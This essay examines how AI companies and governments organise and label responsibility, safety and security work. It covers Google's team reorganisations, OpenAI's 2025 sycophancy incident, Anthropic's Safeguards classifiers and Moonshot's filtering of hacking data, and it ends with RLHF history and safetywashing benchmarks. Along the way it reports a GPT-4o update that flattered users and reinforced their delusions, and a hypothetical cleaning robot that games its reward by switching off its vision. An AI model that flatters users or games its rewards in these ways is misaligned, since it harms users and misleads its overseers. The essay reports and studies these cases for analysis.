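Google's Responsible Innovation team reviewed internal projects for compliance with the company's AI principles. In January 2024, news broke that its founder, Jen Gennai, no longer led it and that Google had moved 90 percent of the team to Trust and Safety, part of the global affairs division. According to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, the changes left employees questioning whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

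The transfer could have strengthened the reviews. Trust and Safety enforces rules on existing products, so its staff may find it easier to get a product changed than researchers would. But checking a project against broad principles is different from checking it against a list of banned content. If the reviewers adopted their new colleagues' methods, they could get better at stopping familiar abuses but become less likely to ask whether Google should start a project at all.

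Three months later, Google divided the rest of its responsibility work between researchers close to its models and testers close to its products. In a memo to employees, *Building for our AI future*, chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was spending more on testing.

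A recent embarrassment explains Google's interest in testing. Its Gemini model had produced historically inaccurate images of people, sometimes replacing White people with people of other races. Google paused the feature, and Pichai called the images biased and "completely unacceptable". Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* gives the episode as background to the reorganization. A responsible AI team might have caught the problem, but an attempt to avoid one kind of bias may also have caused it. The episode is therefore a clearer argument for closer contact between fairness researchers and model developers than for having more of either.

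Pichai wrote in the memo that the changes would help Google deploy "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" products, but he did not mention fairness. Reuters (2024) described the Responsible AI teams as focused on "safe AI development". By then, people outside Google were using "responsible" and "safe" almost interchangeably, though readers who knew the label "Responsible AI" from the dispute over Gebru's paper would have expected a different description.

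### Ninety people move to global affairs

By March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page described two senior review groups. The Responsibility and Safety Council, whose chairs included Helen King, vice president for responsibility, reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with extreme risks from powerful future systems. This division gives the impression that people with "responsibility" in their titles handled ordinary harms and left the extreme ones to others.

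Google's AI responsibility team, which had roughly 90 members, tested the company's models for CBRN risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on their users, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). Other companies would divide this work between a catastrophic risk team and a user safety team. A search limited to teams with "safety" in their names would have missed Google's CBRN testers.

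In late August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the team to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, team members feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to the people developing Gemini, so they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds a concern about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

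Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on its models and products. If Trust and Safety was still part of global affairs, the transfer did bring the team closer to other people who test Google's products, including much of the former Responsible Innovation team. But in 2024 Google had moved responsibility researchers into DeepMind to bring them closer to the models, and now it justified moving a responsibility team out of DeepMind by saying the team would be closer to similar teams. Each reason is sensible alone, but together they suggest that proximity was a convenient explanation for whichever structure Google wanted at the time.

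The staff's worry about access is more concrete than their worry about independence. To test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, the team needs early versions of the model and has to know how developers have changed it. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an anonymous summary, reports that the team keeps its access to DeepMind's computing resources, though this would not replace daily contact with Gemini's developers. It also reports that the safety teams that stayed in DeepMind work on model behavior, privacy and security. These details are plausible but poorly sourced.

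Whether the team lost independence depends on whom it needs to be independent from. It used to work for DeepMind, which builds and releases the models, and now works in global affairs alongside people whose job is to defend Google's interests with governments. A finding that Gemini helps novices with biological weapons would be unwelcome in both places, because DeepMind's managers might worry about delaying a release and lobbyists might worry about giving lawmakers a reason to regulate. DeepMind makes the release decision, through a Launch Review forum that approves new models, so the team's influence now depends on getting its evidence to the organization it left.

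Google may have made the transfer mainly for administrative reasons, without intending to weaken the tests. Earlier that August, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, had announced that Hassabis would hand over daily control of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chair. They did not mention the responsibility team. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that Google was partly absorbing the lab and shifting power from London to its headquarters in California. One called the leadership change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". The transfer of 90 people to a central division fits that trend.

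The staff objected before the transfer took effect, so their objections are predictions. One way to check them is to read Google's own reports. When it released Gemini 3 in 2025, Google published a report comparing the model with the dangerous capability thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. If the CBRN sections of such reports become less detailed or appear later than the models they describe, the staff's fears will look justified. If the reports stay as detailed as before, that will be only weak evidence for Google, because outsiders can't see which tests the team wanted to run but couldn't.

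### Three teams that closed

Google kept moving its responsibility teams around, while Twitter, Microsoft and Meta each closed a team between November 2022 and November 2023. These teams mostly worked on present harms, so their histories mainly show what happened to AI ethics in companies.

| | Twitter | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | Ethics and Society | Responsible AI |
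| Closed | November 2022 | March 2023 | November 2023 |
| Size | Small; one member reportedly kept their job | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Not disclosed |
| Main job | Finding bias in Twitter's own algorithms and publishing the results | Helping product teams apply Microsoft's AI principles | Finding and reducing harm from Meta's AI systems |
| Company's explanation | Heavy losses | A shift of the work into product teams | Bringing staff closer to product development |
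| Where the work went | No visible successor | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI | Mostly the generative AI group |

Twitter's team was unusually open about the company's faults. In 2021 it found that the software that cropped photos favored women over men and White people over Black people. The differences from equal treatment were modest, at 8 and 4 percentage points, but Twitter largely stopped cropping photos automatically. The team then offered prizes to outsiders who found other biases in the software. A week after Elon Musk bought the company, he laid off about half its staff, including Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director. Musk wrote that there was no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

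Microsoft closed its team in two stages, as Platformer reported in March 2023. In October 2022 it moved most of the team's members to other parts of the company. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. He said the team's work was evolving and would happen more within individual product teams. Microsoft then laid off the remaining members as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years.

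Even with that growth in the number of people who write and enforce rules, Microsoft may still have lost the few who explained what the rules meant for a particular design. Former members of the Ethics and Society team told Platformer that product staff often read the Office's principles without knowing how to apply them. The team had filled that gap, for instance with a role-playing game that helped designers imagine who a product might harm. Before it closed, the team had also warned that an image generator could hurt artists by copying their styles.

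Meta broke up its Responsible AI team mainly by reassigning people. The Information reported that most members would join the generative AI group, which built new products, and that others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The team had already lost people in earlier layoffs, and former staff said it had little freedom to act. Some of Meta's fairness work was also a legal obligation, which made it more secure than any team. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over discrimination in housing advertisements required Meta to change how it chose who saw the ads, and that requirement remained after the team closed.

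### Expulsion, cost-cutting or both

The anatomists Gieryn studied expelled the phrenologists by arguing that phrenology was not science. Of these cases, the dispute over Gebru's paper is the most similar, because Dean defended the decision by appealing to research standards. Musk said that Twitter couldn't afford its staff, and did not argue that bias research was bad research or that it belonged to another field.

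Cost is the best explanation for Twitter's cuts to its ethics team, but not a complete one. Musk cut about half of the company and nearly all of the team. Managers rarely spread layoffs evenly, and they tend to keep people who run the service or bring in money. The ethics team did neither, and it published evidence against the company's own product. The deeper cut therefore shows that the team was a low priority, but it doesn't establish hostility to the team's findings.

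Microsoft's case involved both cost-cutting and a decision about where the work belonged. The salaries of the team's last seven members were trivial to a company that had just announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, so saving money can't have been a strong reason to choose that team in particular. The hurry to release OpenAI's models is a better explanation, since a central group that raises objections slows releases. Montgomery's own reason, that ethics works best inside product teams, is a reasonable view of how to organize the work, but it is hard to separate from the hurry because Montgomery gave both reasons in the same conversation.

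Meta's decision looks the least like expulsion, because most of the staff kept their jobs and were supposed to keep some of their duties. Whether they kept those duties depends on what work the generative AI group gave them. An engineer whose job had been checking for discrimination could be moved to improving a chatbot's answers without a layoff or a public announcement.

The researchers continued to work on AI ethics after leaving the companies. Gebru founded an independent institute, which Hanna and Baker later joined. In August 2023 Chowdhury helped organize a public event at a hacking conference where more than two thousand people looked for flaws in chatbots, including biased answers. The researchers could now publish without an employer's approval, but they had lost access to unreleased models and internal data. Chowdhury's volunteers could test chatbots on that scale because Google,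 Meta, OpenAI and other companies had agreed to supply the chatbots.

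## Trust and safety, security and user well-being

Much of the harm from AI occurs when people use it, and companies group the work of preventing this harm under three labels. Trust and safety deals with people who abuse the product, such as a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write thousands of fake messages. Security deals with attackers who target or exploit the system itself, for instance by stealing a model's weights. User well-being deals with harm the product does to its own users, such as when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions.

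The remedy depends on whether the user is causing the harm or suffering it. A company can protect other people by banning a fraudster. When a user has delusions, a ban protects nobody, so the company has to change how the chatbot answers.

### What AI companies took from online platforms

Marketplaces and social networks set up trust and safety teams because they can't vet their millions of users in advance. These teams write rules for users, look for violations, remove content, ban accounts and hear appeals. AI companies adopted these practices and hired people who knew them. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, previously built the trust and safety organization at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*.

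Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the kinds of figures a social network might publish. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but so few users appealed that this is weak evidence of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse cases. Most came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with the fingerprints of known abuse images. For some features of its chatbot, Anthropic publishes the transparency reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

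An AI company can do more than judge what its users post, which is mostly what a platform does, because its own model writes half of every conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, models that are each trained to spot a particular kind of violation and that run during conversations. If one detects a likely attempt to write spam, Anthropic can steer Claude's answer by adding instructions or, in a few cases, stop the answer. The Safeguards team, which runs this system, also advises the staff who train Claude. Before Anthropic launched a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team found that spammers could use it, so the team built a way to switch it off for suspicious accounts.

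### Why companies count this work as operations

Anthropic's Safeguards team does work that an older company document listed under "Trust & Safety". It employs specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Anthropic filed its description of the team under "Product", and its research page has no entry for Safeguards. In a list of its safety practices, Anthropic says its "research teams" study future risks, such as AI that does AI research on its own, while Safeguards tests how well the usage policy works.

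The distinction is understandable. Enforcement is daily work that usually ends in a decision about an account. Enforcement staff also have to keep some of their methods secret, because publishing a detection method helps people evade it. They therefore publish fewer papers than alignment researchers, and a company that measures research by papers will overlook them.

But much of the work is research by any ordinary standard. Anthropic acknowledges that designing the classifiers takes machine learning research, because the classifiers must check trillions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) with little computation and without blocking harmless requests. It dealt with the overlap by creating a separate Safeguards Research Team. Anthropic announced the team on a blog for alignment research and assigned it subjects such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into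 breaking its rules) and monitoring for misuse and misalignment. The "broader Safeguards organization" kept responsibility for user policies and the systems that run alongside Claude. The research team's first leader, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in early 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*.

Safeguards has also taken on part of the work on catastrophic risk. A recruiting post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, says the team focuses on "present day and near future harms". Those harms have included serious misuse of dangerous capabilities since Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 under its safety framework. The Frontier Red Team can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but Safeguards builds the classifiers meant to prevent the model from giving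 that help. A count of only Anthropic's research teams would include the testing but leave out the work on classifiers.

OpenAI's equivalent teams are harder to follow. Andrea Vallone founded its Model Policy research team and for a year led OpenAI's work on how models should respond to users with signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems. She then moved to Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. The same specialist worked under "policy" at one company and "alignment" at the other.

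Anthropic's Safeguards team also works on user well-being. It consults ThroughLine, which provides online crisis support, so that Claude neither refuses to talk about self-harm nor misreads what a user means. When OpenAI denied disbanding its Preparedness team in August 2026, the research leaders it listed did not include anyone for abuse or well-being, though it had no particular reason to mention them in that reply.

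### From a flattering chatbot to a safety test

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made the model more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and OpenAI thinks that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

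Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process. The company relied on the test results and user feedback and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

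The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. They fit the trust and safety model, in which someone asks for something harmful and the chatbot should refuse. A sycophantic chatbot harms people who have asked for nothing wrong, by flattering them or agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's sycophancy changed within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, discussed ChatGPT's default personality and said that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference". That makes sycophancy sound like a matter of taste. Although OpenAI filed its longer May 2 account under "Product", it wrote there that sycophancy could raise safety concerns, including for mental health. It also promised to treat personality, deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch, even where it couldn't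 measure them exactly.

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the things it needed to fix. On October 27, it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* under "Safety". OpenAI's baseline safety tests for new models had long covered suicide and self-harm, and it now added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

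| | Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the baseline tests? | No | Yes | No |
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Acceptable answers in hard automated tests, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |
| Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
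| Estimated reduction in faulty answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

Small percentages of users still amount to many people. If 0.15 percent of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be 750,000 people a week. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in measurement can alter the estimates considerably.

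The largest improvements in the automated tests, such as the rise from 27 to 92 percent, partly reflect the model learning a standard it had not been trained on before. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, then used them both to train the model and to grade it. OpenAI said when it published the results that it had created the two new sets of test questions for this launch. The change was smaller where a standard already existed. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for answers to people who express an intent to harm themselves rose from 0.874 to 0.933.

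The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, because people with medical training compared the answers themselves. They found an improvement, but over the older GPT-4o, not the August version of GPT-5. They agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so even experts don't share a single standard for a good answer.

### Did the harm change, or only the label?

By April 2025, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. According to OpenAI, people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The same flaw could therefore hurt more people. The failed update then gave OpenAI evidence that its tests could miss such a flaw completely.

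In May 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's personality. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Other families also sued, and the US Senate held hearings. The lawsuits came too late to explain the promise, but they may well explain why OpenAI then built tests for these particular emergencies, consulted more than 170 clinicians and published the figures, since a company that expects to defend its product in court needs a record of what it did.

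In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia followed in September. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes their argument that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some users plan violence. The states thus allege that sycophancy was a design choice, while OpenAI had described it as an accident of training.

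*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued under consumer protection law. Such laws punish companies that mislead their customers, so what OpenAI has said about ChatGPT matters. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of calling ChatGPT safe while the product harmed people. If courts accept that argument, describing a product as safe will carry a legal risk, and companies will have a reason to test what they claim, though they could also respond by claiming less.

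OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children and wanted rules for the whole industry. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, two months after Florida's suit and the same month Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over child safety. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that legal pressure contributed to the launch.

The state suits came a year after the new baseline tests, so they could not have caused them. Most likely, people's use of ChatGPT changed first, the failed update exposed a gap, lawsuits gave OpenAI more reason to close it, and the label "safety" came last. The label still had a practical effect, because OpenAI said it would run the new tests on future models. But in October 2025 it did not say what score would stop a release. Its Preparedness Framework also has no category for harm to users' mental health, so these tests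 have no thresholds that trigger set responses, as there are for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

The states suing OpenAI also departed from the companies' categories. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they accused the company of giving life to "cyberhacking agents" alongside their complaints about children and deceived adults.

### Accidents, attacks and a hijacked car

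Engineers conventionally distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against people who mean harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. It defines AI safety as an AI system's ability to avoid "causing unintended harmful outcomes" under uncertain conditions. AI security is the system's ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" and so keep its information confidential, stay uncorrupted and remain available.

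Safety and security can require different tools even when the damage looks the same. For example, random noise may damage a message sent over a network, so the sender attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the text. If the receiver calculates a different number, the message has changed. A checksum doesn't stop an attacker, who can alter the text and calculate a new one. To prevent that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

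Lin and colleagues also describe an attacker who hijacks a self-driving car and makes it crash. They call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. Yet their definition of safety covers only unintended harm, and this attacker may have wanted the crash. Whether it counts as a safety failure depends on whose intentions matter:

- If the developer's intentions matter, the crash is a safety failure, because the developer never wanted it. But then the same is true of nearly all harm from attacks, and safety includes most of security.
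- If the attacker's intentions matter, a deliberate crash is purely a security failure. The crash becomes a safety failure as well if the attacker only wanted to steal the car and lost control of it.

When an attacker crashes a car by disabling its brakes, asking who intended the harm helps trace the cause, but it doesn't settle which team can prevent the next crash. A security engineer would fix the vulnerability the attacker used, while a safety engineer would ask why a command could disable the brakes at full speed. Limiting such commands would also protect passengers from a software bug.

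Language models add a further difficulty because people can misuse them without attacking them. Lin and colleagues classify deliberately using a chatbot to write malicious code as a security matter. The *International AI Safety Report*, which they cite, uses "safety" for preventing malicious use and restricts "security" to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the model's source code. Almost all of the work Anthropic's Safeguards team does on abuse is security under Lin and colleagues' usage, but most of it is safety under the report's. The two usages agree more closely on outside attacks on the system itself, such as stealing its weights.

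Lin and colleagues want clearer terms partly so that funders can direct money at particular risks. They still want the two fields to work together, because a fix in one can cause problems in the other. For example, training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate for ordinary users.

### Two government institutes drop "safety"

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had earlier included systemic discrimination among the harms relevant to safety. The government also announced a new team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

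In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be the industry's main government contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" (department statement, quoted in Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). It would test for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws.

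Both governments thus moved away from everyday harms and kept the severe ones, which is close to what supporters of the narrow definition of AI safety wanted. Britain called this work "security", which suggests attackers, although some severe harms need no attacker. The British institute later created The Alignment Project, the fund for independent alignment researchers to which OpenAI contributed. A misaligned model may cause harm that nobody intended, so the institute was funding safety research by Lin and colleagues' definitions, even though it was named for security.

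The two bodies also continued to test models, sometimes together. In July 2026 they examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind the most recent leading models at cyberattack tasks.

There is little sign that AI companies changed their own vocabulary in response. Anthropic uses the institutes' new names, and its *Threat Intelligence* page gives the team's purpose as improving "the safety and security" of frontier models. Its Frontier Red Team replaced "biosecurity" with "national security" in its list of subjects in 2026, but more than a year after the governments acted. OpenAI, by contrast, filed its mental health work under "Safety" eight months after the British announcement. These examples suggest that companies added "security" where it was useful and kept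 "safety" for everything else.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

In late October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that the two institutes had tested. The company planned to publish the weights within two weeks, so that anyone could download and run the model. Before the release, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and the tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

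Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising as training continued, even though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. To see what the filtering achieved, the company tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

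This work concerns cybersecurity, and its purpose is the usual one of trust and safety, to keep users from harming other people with the product. Lin and colleagues' formal definition of AI security doesn't cover it, because nobody would be attacking Kimi, which would be working properly and doing what its user asked. Yet they classify the deliberate use of chatbots to write malicious code as a security issue. The filtering would count as safety research under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition, since it aims to reduce harm from an AI system.

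The usual trust and safety tools would not have worked here. As Hadley points out, a company that hosts its own model can see who is using it for what, and can restrict or withdraw it. But once people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot can't ban them or run classifiers on their conversations, and they can alter the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, although a determined group could still train the model on the material that Moonshot left out. Preventing abuse of an open-weight model therefore falls to the researchers who choose its training data.

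Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for filtering the data. A week before the release, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malware and restricting AI tools that find security flaws. But Moonshot had to filter the data before it trained the released model, so it probably decided to do so before the proposal appeared.

The filtering only partly reduced the danger. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, so the new one was far better at hacking even without the removed material. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 85.7 percent for a rival open model from DeepSeek. The unfiltered Kimi would have beaten that score and the released one fell short of it, which is roughly what Moonshot had said it wanted.

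## When work that improves the product counts as safety research

When Moonshot filtered its training data, it gave up some of its model's hacking skill, so the work is hard to mistake for product improvement. Alignment research, however, often makes the product better. A chatbot that does what people intend is easier to control and easier to sell, so a company can count the work behind it as safety research, capabilities research or both. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard step in making commercial chatbots.

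### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good behavior. That is simple in a video game with a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's judgments. Their method repeats four steps:

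1. An AI agent plays a game or controls a simulated robot.
2. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer.
4. The agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model.

The reward model uses scores to predict which of two clips a person will prefer. If the clips have total scores of A and B, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal scores give 50 percent, a one-point lead gives 73 percent, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

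Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave two reasons for the research, one about capabilities and one about safety. The method could greatly widen what reinforcement learning can do, because many useful tasks have goals that are hard to specify. It could also help with the worry that AI systems will pursue a badly written objective instead of what people want.

### Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions

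One of the five test cases is a training method that makes a model follow instructions better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's Alignment team did this with GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from being helpful. When someone asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it replied with more story assignments.

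About 40 contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. In tasks where an answer should use only the text provided, its answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

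The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it did not improve significantly on tests of bias. It also usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues presented InstructGPT as alignment research because GPT-3's training objective differed from what its users intended, and because they wanted methods that would also work on future systems. But they also made a business argument that didn't depend on safety. They argued that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3. In a footnote, they acknowledged that companies commonly fine-tune models on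 human data, but said their own purpose was to advance the alignment of general-purpose models.

OpenAI soon made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, called this "the first time our alignment research" had been applied to OpenAI's product. OpenAI released ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, in late 2022.

### The cleaning robot of 2016

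Two of the researchers behind the backflip experiment, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had already helped argue that safety research could look like everyday machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set aside superintelligence, which they thought could lead to imprecise speculation. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from poor design. Their five problems are easiest to see in their example of a robot that cleans an office:

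- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn what to throw away, although people can only occasionally check its choices.
- **Safe exploration:** it should try out mopping techniques without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
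- **Distributional shift:** it learned to clean in a factory and uses the same harsh chemicals in the office.

This framing opened the field to researchers who preferred running experiments to arguing about superintelligence. It also made safety research harder to distinguish from capabilities research, because a company would have to fix these faults anyway to sell the robot.

Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems outside the scope of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They supported work on all of them, but a study of bias in a hiring model would not have addressed one of their concrete problems. Interpretability, which they called transparency, was also outside the paper's scope. Amodei and his co-author Chris Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which does count interpretability as safety research. The paper also classified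 accidents by the technical mistake behind them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) applies three of the problems to real cases and looks for aspects that such frameworks don't adequately address. For instance, a list of design errors doesn't easily cover a manager's decision to use a system where it doesn't belong.

### Three tests, and where each one fails

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition and the footnote about InstructGPT both use the researcher's aim as the test for safety research. This test fails when two groups do the same work with different aims. Under this test, if a bank used OpenAI's procedure to make its own chatbot follow customers' instructions, only OpenAI's Alignment team would have done safety research.

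Judging work by its effect on risk avoids this problem, and reducing risk is presumably the point of the research, but nobody can measure the total effect of a method like RLHF. Christiano and a critic tried to estimate part of it in the comments on his defense of this work, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic credited RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success and thought ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. He guessed that investment on that scale might bring artificial general intelligence forward by one or two weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Neither could check these numbers, which would still have to be weighed against any benefit RLHF had for later alignment research.

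Risk also depends on what a model could do if someone misused it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design. On that view, carefully improving GPT-5's behavior might still leave it more dangerous than a model nobody had tried to make safe.

A third test asks whether the work improves safety more than it improves capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls this "differential safety progress". If engineers improve lane-keeping software so that a car can find lane markings in heavy rain, the car can drive itself on more days and crashes less often. Safety and capability rise together, so the work might not qualify, which is odd because it saves lives. Still, this is the only one of the three tests that researchers have applied to many models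 at once.

### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as passing off capability improvements as progress on safety. To find out which safety benchmarks make this easy, they first built a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put the scores on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most among the models. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the models' scores, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capabilities score.

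Next, they ran the models on safety benchmarks, with scores adjusted so that higher always meant safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability and safety rankings. A value of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative value means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
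|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Oversight of systems that know more than people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Bias, when the text contains the answer | BBQ Disambiguated | 76.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Bias, when the text leaves the answer open | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
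| Resisting sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
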